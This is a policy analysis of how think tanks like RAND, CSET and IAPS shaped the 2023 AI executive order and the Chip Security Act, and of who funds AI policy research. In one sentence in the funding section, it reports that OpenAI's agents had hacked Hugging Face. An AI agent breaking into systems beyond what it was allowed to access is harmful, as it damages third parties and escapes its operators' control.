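RAND researchers advised extensively on the order and helped draft the final documents, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), which summarizes a Politico article. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said more generally that RAND studies critical topics and shares its research and expertise with policymakers. The two accounts are compatible, but neither identifies which passages RAND wrote or who chose the threshold.

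Matheny's public testimony is more specific. He was president of RAND by April 2023, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee on military cybersecurity, six months before the order. He recommended using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. He suggested a threshold of 10^27 "bit operations" for training runs. If each operation works on 16-bit numbers, that is about 6 × 10^25 operations, a little over half the figure in the order.

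Matheny's proposal and the order both relied on the Defense Production Act, which is good evidence of influence because few people thought of using that law for AI safety reports. Their thresholds for computing clusters match much less closely. Matheny suggested 1,000 AI chips, while the order set the threshold at 10^20 operations a second, which would have taken roughly 100,000 of the best chips then on sale.

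The exact figure of 10^26 has another possible source. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung of GovAI and more than 20 co-authors, some from AI companies, gave 10^26 operations as an example of where regulation could begin. But a matching round number is weak evidence of copying. Outsiders estimated that GPT-4, the leading model of the time, had taken about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. An official who wanted to cover the next generation of models without burdening existing ones could easily have chosen 10^26 without reading either proposal.

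Some kind of reporting rule was fairly likely even without RAND. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked Congress to license the most capable models, and in July seven companies promised the White House that they would test models before release. RAND's most plausible contribution was a way to turn these voluntary promises into a legal duty without waiting for Congress.

The rule did not last, which shows why influence over a text is a poor measure of results. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation requiring regular reports in September 2024 but never finished it. A statute would have been harder to repeal, but RAND and the White House could not have got one through Congress that year. The threshold has outlasted the order, since California's 2025 safety law for frontier models also starts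 at 10^26 operations. The drafters may therefore still have some influence through a state legislature that none of them was advising.

### Chip location verification

Of the three cases, location checks on exported chips are the best for studying influence, because most of the proposals are public and dated. This case is also the least finished, since Congress had not passed the main bill by December 4, 2026.

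In October 2023, Erich Grunewald of IAPS and Tim Fist of CNAS estimated a 50% chance that smugglers, if they made a concerted effort, would take more than 12,500 AI chips to China in 2024. An IAPS paper by Asher Brass then compared ways to check a chip's location. In March 2025, IAPS asked the White House for a feasibility study of such checks.

Legislators introduced the Chip Security Act that May, a month before Grunewald and Fist published their best-known estimate, so the estimate can't have prompted the bill. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. The median was 140,000, which was 11 times the midpoint of their earlier forecast. On that median estimate, smuggled chips supplied about 10% of the computing power that China acquired that year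 for training AI, but the true share could have been between 1% and 40%.

Grunewald and Fist had no official count to work from. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. So they built a statistical model that extrapolated from cases reported in the press. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a total stock of about 100,000 Nvidia H100s. Sellers may exaggerate their stock, and two sellers may advertise the same shipment. Grunewald and Fist called these data "patchy and likely unreliable".

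Their wording was sometimes less careful. The summary gives a range starting at 10,000 chips, but a later passage says the evidence "strongly suggests" that smugglers took at least 100,000. A legislator who read only that passage would think the scale of smuggling was much better established than it is.

### Who can claim the Chip Security Act?

IAPS says the Chip Security Act incorporated its research on location verification, and that the AI Action Plan of July 2025 reflected its recommendations. The claim about the plan is plausible, because the plan told officials to explore using location features to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern", and IAPS had made a similar written request four months earlier. But the act was already before Congress when the plan was released, so the plan's drafters could have taken the idea from the bill.

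The act's details are less distinctive than those in the papers. Grunewald and Fist wanted chip owners outside the United States to use software to prove periodically that their chips were not in China. The original Senate bill was close to this. It would have given exporters 180 days to fit chips with location verification and required them to report any chip that turned up in the wrong place, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. The version under discussion in November 2026 would also accept facility inspections or statements from the company, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Allowing more methods makes the bill less attributable to research on any one of them.

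Groups other than IAPS also backed the bill. FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of a hawkish foreign-policy think tank, endorsed it the day before a House committee voted. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns on AI safety, argued that tracking would let American companies export more chips because officials would have less reason to fear diversion. Bill Foster, the bill's leading Democrat in the House, is a physicist who once designed chips, so he may have needed less persuading than most members.

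Events also did much to advance the Chip Security Act. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the computer maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. A week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the indictment had given the effort new urgency.

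In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom American officials suspected of spying for China. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the US government suspects of helping China get restricted chips. China denies that she is a spy. Nvidia reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said there was now "a developing consensus in Congress" on limiting chip exports, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

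The bill was already doing well before the scandal, so the scandal doesn't fully explain its progress. By July 2026 senators planned to add it and two related bills to the annual defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, an article reposted by the Office of Senator Banks (2026). The last obstacle was Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. Scott gave his approval on December 3, shortly before he opened a televised hearing with Huang, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

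At the hearing, Scott cited "troubling reports" of diverted chips (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The reports could have come from IAPS, newspapers or intelligence agencies, all of which had been describing the same problem. Newspapers also supplied many of the cases in Grunewald and Fist's model.

Comparing 2026 with 2025 helps separate these causes. In 2025 Nvidia, with the White House's support, successfully lobbied to remove another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defense bill. Most of the think-tank research on smuggling already existed by then. The main changes in 2026 were the indictment, the scandal and a shift in Nvidia's standing in Congress. The research probably had more influence on what the Chip Security Act would require than on how close it came to passing. Kingdon's model of policy windows would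 also predict this.

The bill could still fail. On the day of the hearing, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at up to 65% and expected Congress and Trump to bargain over them, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). The Office of Senator Warner (2026) announced in May that the Senate had passed another part of IAPS's agenda, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, a whistleblower bill that IAPS says used its research. The bill's rewards for whistleblowers are weak evidence of IAPS's influence, because the Securities and Exchange Commission has long run a well-known program that anyone could copy.

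### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia had long said it had no evidence of chips being diverted to China. In August 2025 it also argued that building "kill switches" or hidden controls into chips would give hackers a way in. This is a serious objection to remote shutdown but applies less to a location check, which only requires the chip to respond to a signal.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected in March 2026 that the bill's tracking methods were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster, the bill's co-sponsor, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia representatives had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", as Newsroom America reports. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment on his account, so Foster is the only source for it.

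On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The announcement largely settled the question of whether tracking is possible. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026), CSET says location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai but not to find a building.

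Three days later Huang told the Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged it. His admission supports Grunewald and Fist's main point, that smuggling happens and matters, but not their figure of 140,000, because he gave no number.

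Nvidia's announcement also reflects influence that a count of laws would miss. The company adopted a form of location tracking before any statute required it, probably in part because it expected one. Even if Congress drops the bill, the research will have had some effect. But Nvidia chose which customers to include and gave no starting date, and without a law it could drop the tracking.

### Why the usual measures mislead

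Think tanks mostly judge their influence by their own lists of successes, which leave out failures. In its review of 2025, IAPS reported progress on location checks and whistleblowers. It did not mention the government's decision that December to allow H200 sales to China, which went against IAPS's advice. Readers therefore can't tell from the review how often officials take IAPS's advice.

Lists of citations are also imperfect evidence of influence. CSET has announced that the White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the Congressional Research Service all cited its work. This shows that people in government found the research and thought it respectable enough to name, but not that it changed their plans, since an official can add a footnote after making a decision. Research can also influence policy without being cited, as when an aide copies a definition from a briefing note.

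The political scientist Donald Abelson made a related argument in *Do Think Tanks Matter?* (2002), which compared American and Canadian institutes. He counted how often they appeared in the media and testified to legislatures, but warned that such counts measure visibility, not influence. They include television appearances that may change nothing and miss advice given to officials in private. They would have mostly missed RAND's part in the 2023 order until a reporter found out about it. Abelson also thought it misleading to ask which think tank is the most influential overall, because one may be good at drawing attention to a problem and another at helping officials write the rules.

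In *Think Tanks, Public Policy, and the Politics of Expertise* (2004), Andrew Rich studied American debates over health care, telecommunications and taxes. He found that experts had the most influence early, while politicians were still working out what the problem was and what could be done about it. Once a bill was close to a vote, politicians mostly used research to support positions they already held. Many think tanks nevertheless focus on this late stage, where they get more publicity.

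Rich's argument fits the chip cases fairly well. CSET published its supply-chain studies before most officials had thought about AI chips, and the studies probably affected what the 2022 rule covered. The smuggling estimate of June 2025 came after the Chip Security Act and mainly gave its supporters a number to quote. The fit is not perfect, because such a number can matter when a vote is close. Early proposals can also fail. Adam Thierer proposed his moratorium on state AI laws a year before Congress took it up, but it still failed in the Senate.

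Rankings are weaker evidence than either author's. The best known was the University of Pennsylvania's *Global Go To Think Tank Index*, which appeared every year until its director died in 2021. It relied on nominations and votes from academics, journalists, donors and think tanks themselves. Such a ranking measures reputation and favors large, old institutions with familiar names. A five-person team that changed one clause of an AI law would probably not appear.

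Surveys at least collect the views of people who use the research. Rich drew on a 1997 survey in which congressional staff and journalists rated the Heritage Foundation as highly influential but considered Brookings more credible. This shows that people can take notice of an institute without trusting it as a source of facts. But officials may not remember where an idea came from. A politician who wants credit for a bill may also play down outside help, and a friendly official may exaggerate it to help a think tank raise money.

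### What a credible evaluation would need

An evaluator should start by listing everything a think tank recommended, before anyone knows the results. IAPS's March 2025 response to the White House would be a good place to begin because it is public and specific. Someone outside IAPS could mark each recommendation as adopted, partly adopted, ignored or contradicted, and do the same for organizations that wanted the opposite. Even a high adoption rate could mean only that a think tank recommends what governments already intend to do.

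Forecasts could help with that problem. Before a report comes out, independent forecasters would estimate the chance that its main proposal becomes policy within, say, two years. They would estimate it again after the think tank has published the report and briefed officials. For the measure that rises from 60% to 75%, the two forecasts would give a rough estimate of the 15-point increase. A single case would prove little, because a scandal or an election in the same period may also change the forecast. Over 50 proposals, an evaluator could see whether a think tank's support usually changes the chance of adoption.

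For important policies, the evaluator also needs to reconstruct how officials made the decision by comparing successive drafts, checking when a phrase or number first appeared, and interviewing the policy's opponents and supporters. For the 2023 order, an early draft with the 10^26 threshold and a note of who suggested it would be better evidence than general statements about RAND's role. Neither the think tank nor its main donor should be able to reward the evaluator for a flattering answer.

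Experiments can test parts of the process. A think tank that can brief only 20 of 40 interested congressional offices could choose them by lottery and then compare how the two groups use the research. The program that matched researchers with offices working on child policy has already run a randomized trial. But offices talk to each other, which would make the effect of the briefings harder to measure, and an experiment can't show what the White House would have done if it had never employed Buchanan.

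An evaluator should also ask whether the policy did any good. If a think tank persuades a government to adopt a harmful rule, that would count as a success in a tally of adopted recommendations, and donors who pay for influence alone may reward it. CSET's part in the chip controls can't be worth more than the controls themselves, and experts still disagree about how much the controls have slowed Chinese AI.

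Much of the evidence is not yet public. The Freedom of Information Act does not cover the National Security Council, where officials did much of the work on the 2022 controls. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can't request the Biden White House's records until January 2030, and some confidential advice can stay closed for up to seven more years.

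## Who pays for the research, and does the money affect the findings?

RAND gets most of its money from the US government, while GovAI has received most of its funding from a single foundation. Many other think tanks combine foundation grants with gifts from the technology companies they study. Funders rarely seem to dictate findings, but they have much more influence over which questions researchers study and who studies them. In AI policy, one donor has had an unusually large share of that influence.

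### RAND, CSET and GovAI

RAND's *How We're Funded* reports revenue of $469.7 million for fiscal 2025. US federal agencies supplied about 71% of it, contributions and foundations about 19%, and private companies less than 1%. Much of this money funds work unrelated to AI. The health department and related agencies, for example, paid $72.6 million, more than the Air Force did.

RAND doesn't publish a separate budget for AI. Donations probably matter more to its AI work than to RAND as a whole, because they pay for much of the work at CAST, its AI center. RAND's large donors include Coefficient Giving, Longview and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* records a gift of $2.5 million in May 2025 for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion. The gift was about 0.5% of RAND's revenue, but it helped start a China research center and a fund for research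 on emerging technology.

Open Philanthropy provided almost all of CSET's initial funding. After the founding grant of $55 million in 2019, it recommended another $8 million in January 2021. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists a further $38.9 million that August, for a total of about $102 million.

CSET's list of donors who made gifts in 2025 does not include Open Philanthropy, its founding donor. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, and Craig Falls, an individual donor, each gave $1 million or more. Eric Schmidt gave between $100,000 and $999,999, Apple less than $100,000 and Nvidia less than $15,000. Open Philanthropy's absence doesn't necessarily mean it has broken with CSET, because the list isn't comparable with the one in CSET's *2024 Annual Report*. That report put Open Philanthropy at more than $10 million, but it seems to have added up gifts from several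 years.

CSET may also still have been spending the earlier grants in 2025. The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, reported in 2021 that the center's latest funding at the time would sustain it through 2025. CSET has not published how much remained, so outsiders can't tell how much its current work depends on the new donors.

GovAI takes no money from for-profit organizations. Its *Conflict of Interest* says most of its funding came from Open Philanthropy, with smaller amounts from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and others. The statement was written before GovAI became fully independent in 2024, and the shares may have changed since.

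### How concentrated is the money?

Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledged that the two organizations provided "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety, and asked other donors to correct Coefficient Giving's "blind spots". It estimated that donors spent $9 billion to $15 billion on climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they spent on AI safety in 2024, which implies roughly $450 million to $750 million for AI safety.

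Spending has grown quickly since then. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post by Coefficient staff from May 2026, projected about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures that year. Good Ventures, one couple's foundation, may therefore be spending more on AI in 2026 than all donors spent on AI safety in 2024. By comparison, lobbying on AI cost a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power* (2026). The two sums aren't directly comparable, because Coefficient's grants also pay for technical research and training, and only part of the money reaches think tanks.

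Some people who share Coefficient's aims also worry about its size. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls a dominant funder "a single point of failure". If that funder misjudges a subject or loses its fortune, there may be no other funder large enough to take over.

### The charge about Anthropic

In 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy had spent tens of millions of dollars on researchers at RAND, CSET, CNAS and other think tanks. It had also set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute. Critics saw a conflict of interest because of the foundation's links to Anthropic:

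- Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021.
- Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board.
- Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Open Philanthropy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.
- Matheny had joined the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board.

Muehlhauser and Matheny have since left those posts. Karnofsky went to work for Anthropic, as Fortune (2025) reported.

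Politico also found that Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, circulated a proposal for licensing advanced AI in April 2023, the month Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to study AI risks. Alstott wrote that he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staff and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesman said the document wasn't final and that Open Philanthropy's money didn't affect RAND's recommendations. The timing doesn't show that the grant led to the proposal, but the secrecy made it harder to judge whether it did.

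In April 2026, the Washington Examiner applied the charge to chip controls. It pointed out that Ben Buchanan worked on the controls while on secondment from CSET, which a major Anthropic investor was funding, and that Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the controls. In September, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) made a similar charge about organizations that warn of AI's possible harms.

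Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic can't explain why CSET researchers took up the idea of controls on chipmaking equipment, because they were already arguing for them in December 2019, more than a year before he invested. Buchanan's program at CSET also had another large donor, the Hewlett Foundation. Its *Georgetown University* lists $2 million for the program in 2019, and the foundation gave another $3 million in 2022. Moskovitz's stake could still have influenced later grants, though neither Politico nor the Examiner published evidence that it did.

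### The replies

Moskovitz has given up the chance to profit personally from his Anthropic shares. The Examiner reported that he transferred them, worth roughly $500 million, to his charity in 2025. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) says that he and Tuna put them into an undisclosed nonprofit. Either way, the new owner gains if Anthropic does well. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026 and at $1.5 trillion when it listed in November. If the nonprofit has kept the shares and pays for AI policy research, its budget depends partly on the success of a company that the research may criticize. Outsiders can't check whether it does either while the couple keep the nonprofit's name private.

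Think tanks also say that funders have no control over their conclusions. CSET told Politico that it has "complete and independent discretion" over its projects and recommendations, and RAND said its guidelines prevent any funder from influencing its analysis. Some of their work supports this. In May 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $10 million to study biosecurity. The following January RAND published a null result from its red-team experiment, which a donor worried about AI and biological weapons had no obvious reason to want. Open Philanthropy had also hoped CSET would make officials less preoccupied with technological superiority, but CSET became best known for studying competition with China.

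The Examiner itself gave another reply, that donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan says he has worked his entire career to keep the United States ahead of China in AI. If so, nobody had to pay him to change his mind. Even then, the charge is partly right, because a rich donor can make one set of sincere opinions much more prominent than another.

### What the AI stock listings may change

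Anthropic's listing on November 19, 2026 could greatly increase the money available for this research. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would be worth about $75 billion at that price. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) values the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI at about $130 billion.

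*Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) is an interview with Alexander Berger, who thought the two companies' listings could lead to about $40 billion in giving a year if the new donors spent a tenth of their assets annually. Most of this would probably go to causes such as global health, but even 1% would be $400 million, more than 30 times what GovAI spent in 2025. The money will take time to arrive, since many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Coefficient also says it has too few staff to investigate possible grants.

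More donors would reduce the field's dependence on Moskovitz and Tuna, but many of the new ones would owe their wealth to a single company, Anthropic. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* predicts that groups which test models or help companies manage risk will benefit most. It predicts little money for PauseAI, which wants to stop development, or for the Abundance Institute, which wants less regulation. Transformer has a similar conflict of interest, which it discloses, because Coefficient is its main funder.

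Anthropic says its benefit fund won't use its shares for lobbying or political giving. That pledge may still allow the fund to support think tanks, because most policy research doesn't count as lobbying under American tax law.

A fall in share prices would also threaten funding. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) argues that independent scrutiny of AI now depends on the value of AI companies. For example, OpenAI brought in the nonprofit Redwood Research, which had received $36 million from Coefficient, to examine how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. If more of this money comes from AI shares, a group that persuades a government to adopt a costly rule could reduce its own donors' wealth. AI safety groups lost a major donor in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and its charitable fund could not pay grants it had promised.

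### Technology companies as donors

Companies that build or sell AI fund think tanks with very different outlooks. CNAS studies military competition, and CDT defends civil liberties, but they share several corporate donors. CDT got 24% of its 2024 income, about $2.5 million, from companies.

| Think tank | Period | Some corporate donors |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | 2025 | Google.org ($1 million or more); Apple and the defense contractor Leidos ($15,000–$99,999 each) |
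| CNAS | October 2023 to September 2024 | Amazon, Microsoft and Northrop Grumman ($500,000 or more each); Google ($250,000–$499,999) |
| CDT | 2024 | Google and Meta ($500,000 or more each); Amazon, Apple and Microsoft ($100,000 or more each) |

Free-market think tanks take corporate money too, but some, including the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), don't publish their donors' names. The Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money* reports that the moderator at an AEI event thanked Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman for their support.

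A donation doesn't show that a company got the findings it wanted. In 2026 CSET researchers concluded that looser chip export controls would help China's military, although Nvidia, which sells the chips, had given CSET money the year before. Nvidia's gift was too small to reveal much about whether donations affect CSET's findings. Google.org gave more, and Google has an interest in many of the subjects CSET studies.

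A 2017 dispute at New America, a Washington think tank, shows what can happen when research threatens a large donor. That June, the European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion for favoring its own shopping service. Barry Lynn, who ran New America's program on monopolies, published a statement praising the fine. In August, the *New York Times* reported that Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, had told New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, that he was displeased. According to the *Times*, she then told Lynn that his program had to leave. Google, Schmidt and his family's foundation had given New America more than $21 million since 1999.

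Slaughter said that Google's money had nothing to do with her decision and that Lynn had broken the institution's standards of openness and collegiality. Google denied any part in the decision. But the *Times* quoted an earlier email in which Slaughter warned Lynn that he was putting colleagues' funding at risk. The dispute removed Lynn and his team from the institution, but it didn't suppress their finding for long, because Lynn's statement remained public and the team set up an independent institute.

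### Altered findings

Funders could influence what a study concludes, which subjects researchers study, or who works in the field. The evidence for changed conclusions comes mostly from outside AI. According to the Quincy Institute, Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas interviewed dozens of current and former think-tank staff and grant managers about nuclear weapons policy. They found self-censorship and, in some cases, censorship by donors. One grant manager said recipients know they might not get another grant "if they're very disloyal". All 45 think tanks in the sample took money from nuclear contractors or from governments with an interest in the weapons. The interviews show that the pressure exists, but without an unfunded group for comparison, the study can't show how often it changes a conclusion.

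Funders also sometimes pay directly for a report. In 2016 CNAS received $250,000 for a private study of whether the United Arab Emirates should join an agreement that limits exports of missiles and drones. The country's ambassador said the study would help push the debate "in the right direction". The Atlantic Council let the same ambassador comment on a draft about Iran. The author accepted some small changes but kept her main argument.

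Medicine has better measurements because many trials test similar treatments. In a 2017 Cochrane review, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that studies sponsored by a drug or device's manufacturer reached favorable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. This comparison is hard to repeat for AI policy because think tanks with different donors rarely study the same question in the same way. The medical evidence is a reason to suspect industry-funded policy research of bias, but it doesn't show how large that bias is.

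### Chosen topics and chosen people

Donors' influence over topics is easier to document because they often describe it themselves. Coefficient's staff wrote in May 2026 that they were putting more effort into creating new grantees. They find a gap in the field, recruit a founder and help start the project. One example they listed was a scorecard for AI companies. This can produce useful work that nobody else would pay for, but it means a few grantmakers decide what counts as a gap. The staff estimated that each new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year.

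Government and industry funders also influence which topics get studied. The Defense Department, for example, approves each project at its federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). In medicine, Alice Fabbri and colleagues found in a 2018 review that companies tend to steer research toward products they can sell. A think tank with technology donors might similarly publish honest work on chips and defense but never examine those donors' market power, and readers wouldn't notice the omission by checking each report for errors.

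Donors can change the debate through their choice of whom to fund, even if every researcher is honest. Suppose 100 equally good researchers are evenly divided over whether governments should license powerful AI. If a donor hires 20 of them, including 15 who favor licensing, officials who consult that group will hear three-to-one support for it. A rule against interfering with findings would not prevent this, because the donor has not changed anyone's mind.

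AI policy shows signs of such selection, but no one seems to have a good measure of it. In an August 2022 document about what became the Horizon fellowship, Open Philanthropy said the program would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued ideological diversity. Horizon told Politico that it did not screen applicants for such beliefs. Coefficient has also said that some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy may not suit Good Ventures. A proper study would compare the views of successful and rejected applicants, but funders keep the necessary records private.

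### What think tanks disclose

American law doesn't require think tanks to name their donors publicly. The Quincy Institute, itself a think tank, scored 50 of the most prominent American ones from zero to five on how much they reveal about their donors. A think tank gets one point each for publishing a list of donors, updating it yearly and naming everyone who gave $10,000 or more. It gets two more points for listing exact amounts, or one for sorting donors into at least four ranges by amount. Nine think tanks scored four or five, 23 scored one to three, and 18 scored zero.

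CNAS and CSIS each scored four. By the same test, CSET's list of 2025 gifts would also score four, because it names every donor and uses four ranges. The running list in CSET's *Funding Policy* would score only three, because it includes an anonymous donor in the $15,000 to $199,999 range. RAND would probably score three, because it lists every donor above $100,000 but doesn't divide them into ranges.

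RAND's list also doesn't always show who recommended a gift, a problem that the score misses. Several entries are donor-advised funds, which pass on money at a client's suggestion. RAND notes that one gift from the National Philanthropic Trust came on Coefficient Giving's recommendation, but lists another from the same trust without saying who recommended it.

The Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* reports that a March 2026 update expanded the tracker to 75 foreign-policy think tanks, about 40% of which disclosed no donors. The earlier figure was 36%, but the sample changed, so the increase doesn't show that secrecy is growing. The tracker is less useful for studying AI policy because it covers money only from governments and defense contractors, which leaves out Coefficient Giving and most technology companies. The Quincy Institute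 campaigns against a militarized foreign policy, which explains its choice of donors to track. Its figures come from the think tanks' own lists, so its position is no reason to doubt them.

### Which safeguards work?

A donor list lets readers look for conflicts of interest only if they know what the donors want. Disclosure is most useful inside the report, next to the recommendation a donor might like, because someone reading a paper on chip exports may never open a separate funding page.

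Recusal can address one person's conflict of interest, but not a conflict that a whole institute has because of its largest funder. CSET keeps an internal register of its employees' outside interests, reviews it twice a year and when projects begin, and may take someone off a project. GovAI's recusal rule also bars people with a strong conflict from offering an opinion.

Refusing money avoids that difficulty. METR told the publication Transformer that it accepts no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, does take money from large AI laboratories. METR's rule is safer for an organization that judges companies' models, although donations from ordinary employees could raise a similar, smaller concern.

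An organization with several donors can more easily survive losing one. Coefficient says many of its best grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source, and it has sometimes matched other donors' gifts to help. But several donors may share the same interest. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gets most of its money from Tallinn, who led the investment round in which Moskovitz bought his Anthropic shares. A grant from that fund gives GovAI a second donor whose stake isn't clearly different from Moskovitz's.

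An endowment, which an institute invests so that it can live on the returns, offers more protection because no donor has to renew it. At a spending rate of 4% to 5% a year, GovAI would need an endowment of about $240 million to $300 million to cover its 2025 costs. That was far beyond the means of most AI institutes when they were founded, but it is less than a third of what Good Ventures expected to spend on AI in 2026. The original donor would still have chosen the subject and probably the first leaders. If the gift came as shares in an AI company, the institute's income would depend on that company until the trustees sold the shares.

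## Can these organizations keep the trust of both American parties?

Some of these organizations have kept the trust of both parties so far, mostly by working on subjects where both want help, such as keeping advanced chips from China. But Republicans have accused several safety-focused groups of serving Democrats, rich donors or foreign governments, and some of these groups have changed how they describe their work since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025.

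A partisan reputation can hurt a think tank because control of the government keeps changing. Republicans won the White House and the Senate in 2024, and Democrats take over both chambers of Congress on January 3, 2027. An institute that only one party trusts can lose much of its audience when the other party takes over. RAND also risks losing contracts, since most of its revenue comes from the federal government.

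Tax status is less directly at risk, because a think tank doesn't lose its exemption for leaning left or right. But a hostile legislator can still ask the tax authorities to investigate, and responding takes time and money even if the think tank did nothing wrong.

### How think tanks show they are nonpartisan

Think tanks hire people who have worked for both parties and testify when either party invites them. Many also take no institutional positions and publish reports as the views of their authors. Colleagues can then disagree in print, and an official can use one paper without endorsing the rest. This doesn't guarantee balance, because an institute with no official view on chip controls could still publish ten papers for them and none against.

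The Horizon Institute, which places technology specialists in government, told the Washington Examiner that "we do not take or advance particular policy positions". The newspaper's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The conservative Heritage Foundation has also recruited Horizon fellows. These placements show that both parties find the fellows useful, but they are not evidence of the fellows' beliefs. A source close to Horizon told the newspaper that the fellows' views varied widely, and some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against heavy regulation.

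### Ties to the Biden administration

Some of the early complaints were bipartisan. In December 2023, leading members of the House Science Committee from both parties criticized a planned research partnership between RAND and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reported. They objected that NIST had not announced a competition for grants connected with the new US AI Safety Institute. They also warned that outside groups' research on AI safety was often secretive and of doubtful quality.

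RAND's president, Jason Matheny, gave critics a reason to connect RAND with President Biden's policies. According to the Washington Examiner, he said at an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and an executive action expected the following week. Former CSET researchers also worked on chip controls in the White House.

Some of this closeness was due to timing. Biden was president when ChatGPT made AI an urgent subject, so anyone who wanted to influence federal policy had to work with his officials. But an institute that celebrates its influence on one administration can't easily convince the next one that its advice was neutral.

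### Senator Cruz's letters

In July 2024, Ted Cruz, then the top Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the Commerce and Transportation Departments, the National Science Foundation and the Federal Trade Commission to ask about AI staff whose salaries came from outside organizations, according to the committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported the letters on July 9, and Cruz wanted answers by July 15.

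Biden's 2023 order required more than 100 actions on AI, and the White House said agencies had completed them on time after hiring only 150 people for AI roles. Cruz found this puzzling and suspected that the agencies had also borrowed staff from outside organizations under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. He named two billionaires, Eric Schmidt and Dustin Moskovitz, and said that large AI companies were in effect shaping policy from the inside.

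The letters' strongest argument was about secrecy. Agencies don't have to report these assignments to the government's personnel office, so the public can't easily find out who is paying whom. The other arguments were weaker, because existing civil servants could have done much of the work, and gifts from a former Google executive and a Facebook co-founder are not payments by Google or Facebook.

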